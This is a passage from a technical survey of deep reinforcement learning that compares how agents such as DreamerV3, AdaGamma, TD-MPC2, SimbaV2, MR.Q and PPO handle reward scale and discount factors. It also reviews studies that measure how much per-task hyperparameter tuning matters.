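Automatic scaling had still not replaced hand-set reward scales in 2026. In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on six Atari games in sequence and measured how much of the earlier games it forgot. ARROW extends DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. The agent is not told which game it is playing. Without reward scaling, the games with the largest returns dominate the actor's updates, and in early trials the agent learned poorly on games with small rewards.

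DreamerV3 handles scale by compressing large values with a logarithm and rescaling returns by their percentiles. Alyahya and colleagues nevertheless multiplied each game's rewards by a fixed number, because an automatic non-linear rescaling of the advantages hurt performance on single games and because they wanted scores that are easy to compare across games. The table lists their scales and the median score of an ARROW agent trained on each game alone. The last column is calculated from the other two.

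| Game | Reward scale | Score when trained alone | Score × scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.05 | 1,540 | 77 |
| Boxing | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.001 | 109,245 | 109 |
| Frostbite | 0.2 | 298 | 60 |
| Seaquest | 0.5 | 440 | 220 |
| Enduro | 0.5 | 707 | 354 |

Scaling reduces the spread in scores from a factor of about 1,200 to a factor of 6. A rough adjustment was evidently good enough for these games.

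To choose the reward scales, Alyahya and colleagues first had to train a separate agent on each game. Each run took about 6 hours on a single GPU, or 36 hours for one run per game, compared with about 50 hours for a full run through the sequence. They needed the separate runs anyway to measure forgetting, but someone who only wanted to use the agent would have to do them just to set the scales. An agent that met a new game later would have no scale for it. Alyahya and colleagues warn that the reward scale will be a critical hyperparameter on other unscaled tasks, and they suggest PopArt where calibrating in advance is impractical.

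Their other test used six variants of the platform game CoinRun, which all have the same rewards, and it needed no scaling. The problem therefore comes from combining tasks with different rewards, not from learning several tasks in a row.

### A discount factor for every state

Meta-gradients can adjust settings besides the discount factor, such as the weights of the parts of a combined loss, during training. The self-tuning actor-critic of Zahavy and colleagues (2020) belongs to this line of work. Schaul and colleagues consider such methods very general but say they often require a lot of computation.

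Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, go further and let the discount factor vary from state to state, reasoning that the critic's predictions are more reliable in some states than in others. A small extra network outputs a value γ(s) for each state, usually limited to between 0.9 and 0.999, and the agent uses it in place of the fixed γ to compute its targets.

The obvious way to train this network is to choose the γ(s) that makes the squared TD error smallest. That fails, because the discount factor is part of the target it would be judged against:

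δ = r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s)

The prediction V(s′) is uncertain and keeps changing during training. A smaller γ(s) gives it less weight, so the targets vary less and become easier to predict. At γ = 0, the critic only has to predict the next reward. The error shrinks even though the network has learned nothing about which states need a long horizon.

Wang and colleagues showed this with SAC on a navigation task in which a simulated robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They recorded the learned discount in 2,048 fixed states, with five seeds. When the network minimised the TD error, the discounts averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation across states of only 0.0014, so every state got nearly the same value. Without extra penalty terms that keep the values away from the limits, every state ended up at the minimum of 0.9. Testing the discount on data the critic had not just trained on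 did not help, and the average was again 0.9 on all three main tasks.

AdaGamma instead trains γ(s) to match a separate five-step estimate. The agent computes this estimate by adding up five real rewards and the critic's prediction for the state after them, using a reference discount that the network cannot change directly. It then looks for the γ(s) that makes r + γ(s)V(s′) equal to the estimate. If the reward is 1, the prediction for the next state is 10 and the five-step estimate is 10.6, the best γ(s) is 0.96, and a lower value would make the match worse. With this objective, the average discount on the navigation task was 0.971 and the standard deviation was about 15 times larger than before. The return rose only from 26.4 to 27.2, so the collapse had done little damage on this task.

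It did far more on others. SAC with the cross-checked discounts scored 616 on Humanoid, against 5,371 with an ordinary fixed discount of 0.99. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of fixed discounts, and their average returns for SAC show how narrow the good range can be:

| Discount factor γ | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 724 | 1,223 |
| 0.95 | 3,280 | 3,237 |
| 0.97 | 6,185 | 3,602 |
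| 0.98 | 6,346 | 3,761 |
| 0.99 | 5,371 | 3,101 |
| 0.999 | 5,576 | 918 |
| AdaGamma | 6,908 | 4,130 |

AdaGamma beat every fixed discount on both robots, but choosing a better fixed value gave about two thirds of its gain over the default of 0.99. On Ant, the best fixed value tried was 0.975, which scored 3,779. AdaGamma scored 351 points higher, but the standard deviation of its score across seeds was 1,155, so five seeds cannot confirm the lead. On Humanoid, the lead was larger and the reported variation much smaller. A simple rule that lowers γ wherever SAC's two critics disagree reached 6,606 there, which is most of the way to AdaGamma's score without its special objective.

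It is also unclear how much the differences between states matter, because the learned discounts averaged close to their upper limit of 0.999, which leaves little room for variation. The average was 0.9989 on the navigation task in the main SAC runs and 0.9990 with PPO on Ant. One possible cause is the reference discount, which slowly follows the average of the learned discounts in the main runs and may have drifted upward with them. The average was 0.971 in the collapse test, which kept the reference fixed but also used shorter runs.

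On Ant, the discount AdaGamma learned averaged 0.9733 with SAC and 0.9990 with PPO, which correspond to horizons of about 37 and 1,000 steps. The robot and its rewards were the same, so the learned discount depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

AdaGamma has several settings of its own, including the range of γ(s), the length of the multi-step estimate and the weights of the penalty terms. With SAC, Wang and colleagues set the lower limit of γ(s) to 0.97 on Ant but 0.9 on the other two main tasks. On the navigation task, PPO scored 26.3 with a five-step estimate but only 16.1 with a 20-step one.

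They also tested the method outside simulation, on the platform of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, where the agent chose which coupons to offer users. Over four weeks, they randomly split about a million users between SAC with AdaGamma and standard SAC. The AdaGamma group consistently placed more orders in response to the recommendations, and the difference was statistically significant. The overall discount rate differed by less than 0.1 percent between the groups, so more generous coupons do not explain the result.

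The trial had only two groups, so it cannot show whether a better fixed discount factor would have done as well. The results on simulated robots suggest that it might have. The team also still set the reward scale by hand. The reward combined the absolute growth in a user's orders, the relative growth and a penalty for deep discounts. Because these have different units, the team rescaled each one separately, then added them using weights it chose.

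## One fixed configuration for many tasks: DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2

PopArt and learned discount factors adapt an agent to each task while it trains. DreamerV3 relies more on fixed transformations that reduce the effect of reward size, so it can use the same learning settings, including the discount factor, on every task. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested it on more than 150 tasks from eight benchmarks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. On the 57 Atari games, its median score was 830 percent of the human level, compared with 180 percent for a PPO agent that also used one configuration. *Nature* published the journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in 2025.

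DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the next observation, the reward and whether the episode ends. It uses this model to generate imagined sequences of 15 steps from stored states, and trains the actor and critic on them. The critic's prediction accounts for the rewards after the last imagined step.

### Compressing large values with symlog

A network trained with a squared loss can diverge when its targets are large. Capping the gradient avoids this but makes learning very slow, because a prediction that has to climb from 0 to 10,000 moves only a little at a time. Normalising by running statistics, as PopArt does, changes the targets whenever the statistics change. DreamerV3 instead passes large numbers through a fixed function:

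symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

Its inverse, symexp(x) = sign(x) · (e^|x| − 1), converts the network's output back to the original units. Symlog maps 0.01 to 0.00995, 1 to 0.69, 100 to 4.6, 10,000 to 9.2 and a million to 13.8, so small values hardly change and large ones are strongly compressed.

Symlog with a squared loss suits the robot's sensor readings, but it gives the wrong average when returns are random. Suppose a state leads to a return of 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, so the average return is 500. The squared loss trains the network to predict the average of the transformed values, which is 3.45, and symexp converts that to about 31.

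### A critic that classifies

DreamerV3 therefore treats predicting rewards and returns as classification. The critic outputs probabilities for 255 fixed values, called bins, and its prediction is their probability-weighted average. The bins are found by applying symexp to evenly spaced numbers from −20 to 20, so they range from about −485 million to 485 million. Each bin far from zero is about 17 percent larger in magnitude than the next one closer to zero.

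The training target splits its weight between the two bins nearest the return, an encoding called two-hot. A return of 1,000 falls between the bins at 872 and 1,021, so the target puts 14 percent on the lower and 86 percent on the upper, which averages to 1,000. In the example of 0 or 1,000, the critic learns to put half its probability near each value, which gives the correct average of 500.

The critic trains on the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the target. The gradient for each output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which is always between −1 and 1. Multiplying all rewards by 100 moves a large target up by about 29 bins, but the gradients stay within that range. The output weights start at zero, so the new critic predicts 0 for every state instead of random values.

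The bins are less helpful for very small returns. The bin next to 0 is at 0.17, so the target for a return of 0.001 differs from the target for zero by only 0.6 percent of its weight.

### Dividing returns by their percentile range

The actor still needs a reward signal of a predictable size, because DreamerV3 has an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of 0.0003. In each batch, the agent measures the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the returns and keeps a running average of it, S. The actor then moves along

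(R − V)/max(1, S) · ∇log π + 0.0003 · ∇H

where R is the return and V the critic's prediction. Percentiles keep a few freak episodes from setting the scale, as the smallest and largest return would. The lower bound of 1 matters when rewards are rare. If almost every return is near zero, S is tiny, and dividing by it would blow up the critic's noise.

Suppose the 5th percentile is 20, the 95th is 520, and one action has an advantage of 50. The table shows the effect of multiplying all rewards by a constant.

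| Rewards multiplied by | Percentile range | Advantage | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Large rewards no longer affect the balance with the entropy bonus, but in the bottom row the bonus counts 200 times as much as it did originally, because the method scales large returns down without scaling small ones up. Hafner and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that the agent explores more when it has found little reward. They also tried normalising advantages, dividing by the standard deviation, and holding entropy at a target as SAC does, but found no settings for these that were stable across the benchmarks.

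None of the devices removes a constant offset from the rewards either. At DreamerV3's discount factor, adding 100 to every reward in a continuing task adds about 33,000 to every value. Near a value of 300, the bins are about 50 points apart, so a 10-point difference between two states shifts 20 percent of the weight between adjacent bins. Near 33,000, the bins are about 5,600 apart, and the same difference shifts 0.2 percent. The critic would have to learn that small shift precisely to rank the two states correctly.

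### A direct test of reward scale

BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic environments, includes five tasks that each have an ordinary version and a version with rescaled rewards. Hafner and colleagues list the scores for each, and the table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Ordinary rewards | Rescaled rewards | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
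| DQN | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| PPO | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent actor-critic | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

DreamerV3 scored highest with rescaled rewards, but PPO lost the least from the rescaling. The PPO agent in these experiments normalises its rewards and advantages, and this ordinary normalisation handled the changes of scale as well as DreamerV3's techniques did. PPO's score of 0.60 reflects weaker play on these tasks in general. On one of the five, it scored no better than random play with or without rescaling.

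The *Nature* paper also removed the techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that all of them helped on average. Balancing the world model's losses mattered most, followed by return scaling and the classification critic. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made no difference on others, as one would expect if each handles a difficulty that only some tasks have.

### A single discount factor and the Minecraft diamond

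DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997 on every task, an effective horizon of 333 steps. In Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times per second, this horizon is about 17 seconds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find a diamond, and at this discount a reward that far away has a weight below 10⁻³⁰. Yet all ten DreamerV3 runs found a diamond within 100 million steps, without human data or retuning. Other agents that Hafner and colleagues had tuned for the game never found one.

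The rewards make this possible because the agent earns 1 point for each of 12 items on the way, from a log to an iron pickaxe to the diamond. It never has to connect its first action with a reward 20 minutes later. Hafner and colleagues took these milestones from an existing competition and, following earlier work, made blocks break faster. Otherwise an untrained agent with 25 actions would have to pick the same one about 400 times in a row, which has a chance of roughly 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. The fixed discount factor worked on a version of Minecraft whose rewards and controls already suited an agent with a short horizon. Even so, the trained agents found diamonds in only 0.4 percent of episodes.

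Some settings change between benchmarks. DreamerV3 trains on 32 stored steps for every new one on Atari and on 1,024 in BSuite, and the preprint used a network of 12 million parameters for robot control and 200 million elsewhere. Hafner and colleagues chose these values to fit the available experience and computation. This is much easier than tuning, because an engineer knows the budget before training starts, and both more training and larger networks improved results predictably.

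### TD-MPC2 computes its discount from the episode length

TD-MPC2 also learns a world model, but it uses the model to plan. Before each action, it simulates hundreds of three-step action sequences in the model and scores each by adding the predicted rewards to the critic's prediction of what follows. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, ran it on 104 continuous control tasks from four benchmarks with what they call a single set of hyperparameters. TD-MPC2 borrows its handling of reward scale from DreamerV3. It predicts rewards and values by classification over 101 bins on a logarithmic scale, and it divides values by their 5th-to-95th percentile range.

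The discount factor, however, differs between tasks. The list of hyperparameters gives its value as "Heuristic", and an appendix contains the rule:

γ = (T/5 − 1)/(T/5), limited to between 0.95 and 0.995

where T is the expected number of decisions in an episode. This simplifies to 1 − 5/T, so the effective horizon is one fifth of an episode, within the limits.

| Decisions per episode | Discount factor γ | Effective horizon |
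|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.975 | 40 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.995 | 200 |

So TD-MPC2 uses one hand-written rule to set the discount factor, and the rule gives different values for different tasks. Even the version that learns 80 tasks in one network uses a separate γ for each. Two other settings follow similar rules. The amount of experience the agent collects before training depends on the episode length, and the number of planning rounds depends on the number of action dimensions.

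The rule also corrects for changes in how often a robot acts. If the robot acts twice as often, T doubles and the horizon stays at one fifth of the episode in seconds. Engineers otherwise have to remember to make this correction.

Whether a fifth of the episode is the right horizon depends on the task. On Farrahi and Mahmood's reaching and balancing tasks, with an action every 16 milliseconds, TD-MPC2's rule would give horizons of 0.48 and 3.2 seconds. SAC did best with about 0.1 and 12 seconds, so the rule comes closer than γ = 0.99 but is off by a factor of about four. TD-MPC2 might do best with different horizons from SAC, but episode length is clearly a poor guide to how long an action's consequences last.

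The rule also needs an episode length, and each of the 104 tasks had a fixed one. For tasks of variable or unknown length, Hansen and colleagues suggest using the average length, an educated guess, or a discount factor of 0.99. A continuing task has no episode length to use in the formula.

The TD-MPC2 experiments used the same discount factors for SAC and the original TD-MPC as for TD-MPC2, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much the rule for setting them contributes. TD-MPC2 outperformed both baselines in all four benchmarks, with three seeds per task, even though the baselines had other settings tuned for individual tasks. The result on MyoSuite, a set of tasks for a simulated hand with muscles, is the most convincing because the researchers had not run TD-MPC2 on it before the reported experiments. TD-MPC2 did at least as well as the other agents on every MyoSuite task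 but one.

### Newer agents: SimbaV2, MR.Q and their successors

SimbaV2, the SAC agent of Lee and colleagues, uses the same hyperparameters across 57 control tasks. It controls scale inside the network as well as in the rewards. Each layer rescales its signals to length 1, and the agent does the same to the weights after every update, so large targets cannot inflate the critic's internal signals or weights. The size of the updates relative to the weights stayed steady during training, whereas it fluctuated in an earlier version without these constraints.

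SimbaV2's critic is also a classifier, over a fixed range of returns that ends at G_max. The agent has to fit the rewards into that range, so it divides each one by

max(√(σ² + ε), G_seen/G_max)

where σ² is the variance of a running return, ε is a tiny constant and G_seen is the largest running return so far. Suppose the returns have a standard deviation of 50, the largest is 1,000 and the range ends at 10. The two terms are 50 and 100, so the agent divides by 100, and the largest return just fits. (The printed formula for the running return multiplies the previous return by 1 − γ where a discounted return needs γ, presumably a misprint.) Lee and colleagues chose not to subtract the average reward, because of what an offset can do in episodic tasks.

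MR.Q uses neither planning nor imagined experience. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) trained it with one set of hyperparameters on 118 environments, including Atari and robot control. It learns to predict rewards and future states only to get a good representation of states and actions, which an ordinary actor and critic then learn from. Images and sensor readings need different input layers, but the rest of the agent is the same. MR.Q sets its reward scale from the average reward in the replay buffer. It recalculates this average only when it updates the slow copies of its networks, so the scale of the targets stays fixed between those updates.

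Fujimoto and colleagues also compare the standard settings of Rainbow, a common agent for Atari, and TD3. The learning rates differ by a factor of 16 and Adam's ε by a factor of 15,000, yet both agents use γ = 0.99. Researchers evidently changed that value less than almost any other setting when they moved from games to robots.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds planning to MR.Q. It also keeps all hyperparameters fixed across benchmarks, but some differ from MR.Q's. The weight of one prediction loss rose from 1 to 20, another from 0.1 to 1, and the number of critics from 2 to 10. Each of these agents uses one configuration for many tasks, but changing the algorithm involved new tuning.

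Planning may be unnecessary. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single MR.Q agent on many control tasks at once and compared it with Newt, a recent agent that plans with a world model. With five seeds, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks. They argue that planning adds computation and sensitive hyperparameters. In a smaller experiment on two robots, adding MR.Q's prediction losses to PPO also made it less sensitive to the size of its network, but this result doesn't show whether PPO became less sensitive to the discount factor or the reward scale.

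### Moving DreamerV3's devices to PPO

If symlog and the other techniques solve the scale problem in general, they should help other agents too. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added them to a well-tested version of PPO. They ran experiments on 57 Atari games with three seeds each and 35 DeepMind Control Suite tasks with five seeds each, using more than 10,000 GPU hours.

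The devices helped PPO only when the rewards were not already a reasonable size. On Atari without reward clipping, where the highest possible returns range from 10 points in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, PPO with all the devices did much better than PPO without them and recovered most of the performance of PPO with clipped rewards. When the rewards were clipped, the devices made no real difference. On the control tasks, where no episode can earn more than 1,000 points, they made PPO worse.

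Symlog accounted for most of the gain. Adding it alone greatly improved PPO on Atari with unclipped rewards, and it was the only technique whose removal hurt performance there. The classification critic seemed to hurt performance throughout, and removing it improved scores on the control tasks.

One possible reason is that Sullivan and colleagues used evenly spaced bins from −20 to 20 and applied symexp to the average. The version of DreamerV3 described above places the bins at symexp of those numbers and averages in ordinary units. Averaging on the logarithmic scale brings back the error from the earlier example, where the critic predicts 31 instead of 500 when the outcome is 0 or 1,000. Sullivan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

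The devices also needed some tuning. Without symlog, the classification critic needs a range of bins in ordinary units. Sullivan and colleagues set this range by hand, after looking at the values that occurred in training, to ±15,000 for unclipped Atari and ±1,000 for the other settings. The choice of range had a significant effect. DreamerV3's running average of the percentile range changed too quickly for PPO on the control tasks, where returns could fall to zero, so they slowed it down, by different amounts for control and Atari. They also searched for a better learning rate, entropy weight and critic weight for the modified PPO, but this brought no improvement.

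These results show that a technique that compensates for differences in reward scale in one agent can be useless or harmful in another. They do not show that the techniques are unimportant in DreamerV3, because PPO differs from it in many ways and DreamerV3's own ablations found that they matter.

### How far the single configurations reach

The benchmark results show that one configuration can do well on many tasks, which is strong evidence against the view that deep reinforcement learning always needs per-task tuning. But averages can hide complete failures. On the Atari game Skiing, which gives a large penalty at every step, DreamerV3 scored −29,965, far below both random play (−17,098) and a human player (−4,337). PPO and the planning agent MuZero did just as badly. In Deep Sea, a BSuite task that requires systematic exploration, DreamerV3 scored 0, whereas Bootstrapped DQN scored 1.

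Hansen and colleagues write that no known algorithm masters every task without tuning. In their experiments, DreamerV3 was prone to numerical instability when controlling a simulated dog and struggled with fine manipulation of objects. TD-MPC2 cannot yet handle discrete actions such as button presses.

The fixed values are also not always the best. *HarmonyDream* (2023) continually rebalances the losses of DreamerV3's world model during training, which greatly improved results in Minecraft and helped on robot manipulation. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lowered DreamerV3's discount factor to 0.995 and *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lowered it to 0.99, which shortens the horizon from 333 steps to 200 and 100, respectively. Alyahya and colleagues went back to setting reward scales by hand.

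A good score at one setting also doesn't show how well nearby settings would work. DreamerV3 could score well at γ = 0.997 whether it tolerates everything from 0.95 to 0.9995 or collapses at 0.99. DreamerV3 held up well when Hafner and colleagues varied the network size and the amount of training per step, but those settings don't depend on a task's delays and rewards. *Flying on Imagination*, a 2026 study of drone navigation, has the same limitation. It searched over network sizes and sequence lengths, found that one DreamerV3-style configuration could be reused across environments, and judged that configuration by how well the world model predicted images.

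An engineer with a new task needs to know how much performance drops when a setting is slightly wrong, and on how many tasks this happens. Measuring this requires sweeping the settings on every task, which takes a lot of compute for agents of this size. Training DreamerV3 once on one Atari game took almost eight days on a GPU, so testing five discount factors on all 57 games with a single seed would take about six GPU-years.

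## PPO in 4.3 million runs: how much of the score comes from tuning each task

Sweeping the settings on every task is practical if the agent is small enough. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) trained small PPO agents on simulated robots. Their 4.3 million runs took about 4.5 years of GPU time, or roughly half a minute per run. They used the results to calculate how much of PPO's score comes from choosing the settings separately for each robot.

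### The score lost by using one setting everywhere

Adkins and colleagues scored each run by its average return over the whole of training, so an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level later. Because returns differ in size between robots, they rescaled the scores for each robot, setting the 5th percentile of all observed scores to 0 and the 95th to 1.

Hyperparameter sensitivity is then the difference between two averages. The first is the average score when every task gets its own best setting. The second is the average score of the single setting that does best across all tasks. Suppose there are two tasks and two settings:

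| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Setting B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Best setting for each task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

With per-task tuning the average is 0.85, and the best single setting is B with 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

The sensitivity depends on which settings and tasks the study includes. Adding a third setting that scored 0.75 on both tasks would lower it from 0.20 to 0.10. Adding instead a third task on which A and B both scored 1 would lower it from 0.20 to 0.13, although the algorithm would be no easier to use on the first two tasks. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look robust by adding easy tasks, though rescaling the scores partly counteracts this.

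Low sensitivity also doesn't make an algorithm good by itself, since an agent that scores 0.1 with every setting on every task has a sensitivity of zero. The paper therefore plots sensitivity against the tuned score and uses both to evaluate a change to an algorithm.

Even the score of the best single setting is higher than an engineer should expect on a new task, because the researchers picked that setting after seeing the results on all the tasks.

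### How many settings need tuning

Adkins and colleagues count 3 hyperparameters in Q-learning (1989), 16 in DQN, 24 in PPO and 41 in DreamerV3, not including the size and shape of the network. Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs careful tuning of a single setting and the other of a dozen.

Their second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of settings an engineer has to tune per task to reach 95 percent of the fully tuned score, with all other settings kept at the values of the best single configuration. In the example above, the target is 95 percent of 0.85, or about 0.81. If tuning only the learning rate for each task gave 0.78, and also tuning the entropy weight gave 0.82, the dimensionality would be 2.

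Both measures can use the runs of an ordinary grid search, so they need no extra training.

### Seven versions of PPO on five robots

The robots were Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d in Brax, a simulator that runs on GPUs. Adkins and colleagues varied the learning rates of the actor and the critic, the entropy weight, and λ, which controls PPO's advantage estimate. Five values of each give 625 settings. (The printed list of actor learning rates has only four values; 0.001 is presumably missing.) They ran each setting 200 times per robot, with 3 million steps per run.

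They did this for plain PPO, without reward scaling or clipping, and for six versions that each add one form of normalisation. Three normalise the advantages, two normalise the observations, and one applies symlog to the critic's targets.

The most common form is per-minibatch advantage normalisation. Before each update, PPO subtracts the minibatch's average advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Advantages of 2, 4 and 12 become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. If every reward is 100 times larger, the advantages become 200, 400 and 1,200, but the normalised values stay the same, so their balance with the entropy bonus does too. Advantages of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.012 also give these values, even if such small differences are only noise in the critic's estimates.

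The other two forms are DreamerV3's percentile scaling, with and without a lower bound on the divisor.

The table summarises the results relative to plain PPO. The last column, the score of the best single setting, is the tuned score minus the sensitivity.

| Change to PPO | Score with per-task tuning | Sensitivity | Score of the best single setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-minibatch advantage normalisation | higher | higher | higher |
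| Percentile scaling | higher | higher | lower |
| Percentile scaling with a lower bound | higher | higher | lower |
| Symlog on the critic's targets | lower | perhaps slightly higher | lower |
| Normalised observations (two versions) | about the same | perhaps slightly lower | unclear |

No version of PPO both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three forms of advantage normalisation raised both. With per-minibatch normalisation, the tuned score rose by more than the sensitivity, so this version would also help an engineer who uses one setting for all five robots. With percentile scaling, the sensitivity rose by more, so that engineer would do better with plain PPO.

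This is surprising, because the purpose of advantage normalisation is to make one entropy weight work on many tasks. Adkins and colleagues list a setting for each robot, apparently the best one, and for plain PPO no two robots share it:

| Robot | λ | Entropy weight | Actor learning rate | Critic learning rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 39 |
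| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2,312 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1,003 |
| Swimmer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 33 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 761 |

The entropy weight in these settings varies by a factor of 100 between robots. With each form of advantage normalisation, this falls to a factor of 10, as intended. But the actor's learning rate varies by a factor of 1,000 with percentile scaling, and the critic's by a factor of 100 with per-minibatch normalisation, compared with 10 for each in plain PPO. The need for tuning seems to have moved from the entropy weight to the learning rates. However, each of these settings is the highest-scoring of 625, and others may have scored almost as well.

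In the dimensionality analysis, if an engineer can tune only one setting per robot, the most valuable one is λ for plain PPO but the critic's learning rate for PPO with percentile scaling. The entropy weight is among the three most valuable settings for plain PPO but not for the two percentile versions. Percentile scaling also increased the number of settings an engineer must tune to reach 95 percent of the full score.

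Symlog did badly in this experiment, although it had helped PPO a lot on Atari games with unclipped rewards. On Ant, the average return was only 9 with symlog, compared with 39 for plain PPO. The choice of tasks probably explains the poor results. The returns in the table differ by a factor of about 70, far less than returns on Atari, and Adkins and colleagues suggest that reward sizes may not vary enough across their robots for the benefit of symlog to show.

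Dropping any one of the five robots left most versions in about the same position relative to plain PPO. However, the study overstates how well unstable settings perform, because it excluded a setting only if more than 10 percent of its runs diverged, and otherwise averaged the runs that had not. An engineer who trains one agent could get a run that diverges.

The grid for λ stops at 0.9, which was the listed value for three of the five robots, so a higher value might have done better. The study also kept the discount factor γ fixed. Testing five values of γ would have raised the number of runs to almost 22 million.

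### Sweeps that include the discount factor

Kleuker and colleagues compared tuning SAC and PPO for each task with using one configuration for all tasks. They varied the discount factor together with all the other settings, so their figures do not show how much of the drop in score from sharing one configuration came from γ.

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, varied one setting at a time. They trained two value-based agents on 26 Atari games in about 108,000 runs, with five seeds per setting. The agents were DER, a version of Rainbow retuned for very short training, and a variant of DQN.

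The discount factors ranged from 0.1 to 0.999. For DER trained on 40 million frames, the standard value of 0.99 was the best on 12 games. It was the worst on Private Eye, and on Gopher a discount factor of 0.9 scored 4.5 times as high as 0.99. No single value of γ was best on even half of these games.

Good hyperparameter values also changed with the amount of training, which was either 400,000 or 40 million frames. At 400,000 frames, the best targets added up about 10 real rewards before using the critic's prediction, but at 40 million, shorter sums did better, down to a single reward for DER. On Gopher, using one real reward instead of DER's standard 10 raised the score 28-fold. The best value of Adam's ε rose from below 0.00015 to 0.015 with more training. Settings tuned on short runs to save time may therefore be wrong for long ones.

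Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared all the settings by ranking each one's values in every situation and measuring how far each value's rank moved between situations. The scale ran from 0 for no movement to 1 for a move from best to worst. The ranks moved little between the two agents, more between amounts of data and most between games. Part of this order comes from the method, which uses the gap between a value's highest and lowest rank. That gap tends to be larger over 26 games than over two agents.

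The largest study to vary γ covers offline learning, where the agent trains only on stored data. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, sampling γ between 0.9 and 0.999. They measured a setting's importance by its rank correlation with the score, which is 1 if the score always rises as the setting increases, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no trend.

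In continuous control, γ was the most influential setting for BCQ, an algorithm that only considers actions similar to those in the data. For other algorithms it was another setting, such as network size. On Atari, the learning rate was the most influential setting for every algorithm, and γ mattered little. For CQL, which is designed to underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions, the typical correlation with the score was 0.66 for the learning rate and 0.10 for γ.

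A rank correlation can badly understate the importance of γ, because the best discount factor usually lies in the middle of the range. In the AdaGamma experiments, for example, SAC did far better on Ant at γ = 0.98 than at 0.9 or 0.999. The score changed fourfold across the six fixed values in the earlier table, but its rank correlation with γ is only −0.2.

Two smaller studies reached different conclusions about how much the discount factor γ matters. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) trained agents in one physics simulator, tested them in another, and found that the learning rate and γ were the most influential of the settings the algorithms share. HalfCheetah was the most sensitive task, while balancing a simple pendulum worked across most of the range. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, swept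 the settings on one task with three seeds and found that γ and λ mattered less than the learning rate.

Adkins and colleagues define sensitivity as how much an algorithm's score depends on tuning each task separately, so a sweep on one task cannot measure it. A setting can have a large effect on every task and still need no per-task tuning if the same value is best everywhere. The Atari and robot results show that the best γ differs between tasks.

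### Tuning that fits the seeds

Tuning by trial and error means running many settings and keeping the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck. Suppose 50 settings all have a true average score of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 between seeds. If each setting is run once, the best score will be about 145 on average, and the extra 45 points will be entirely due to luck. With five seeds per setting, the best average will still be about 120.

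In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured this effect by tuning agents on some seeds and then retraining them with the chosen settings on ten new ones. In one task, Acrobot, the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum and loses a point for each step it takes, with at most 500 steps per episode. The table shows the average number of points PPO lost, so lower is better. Random search tries settings at random, while DEHB starts many short runs and continues only the promising ones. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs.

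| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

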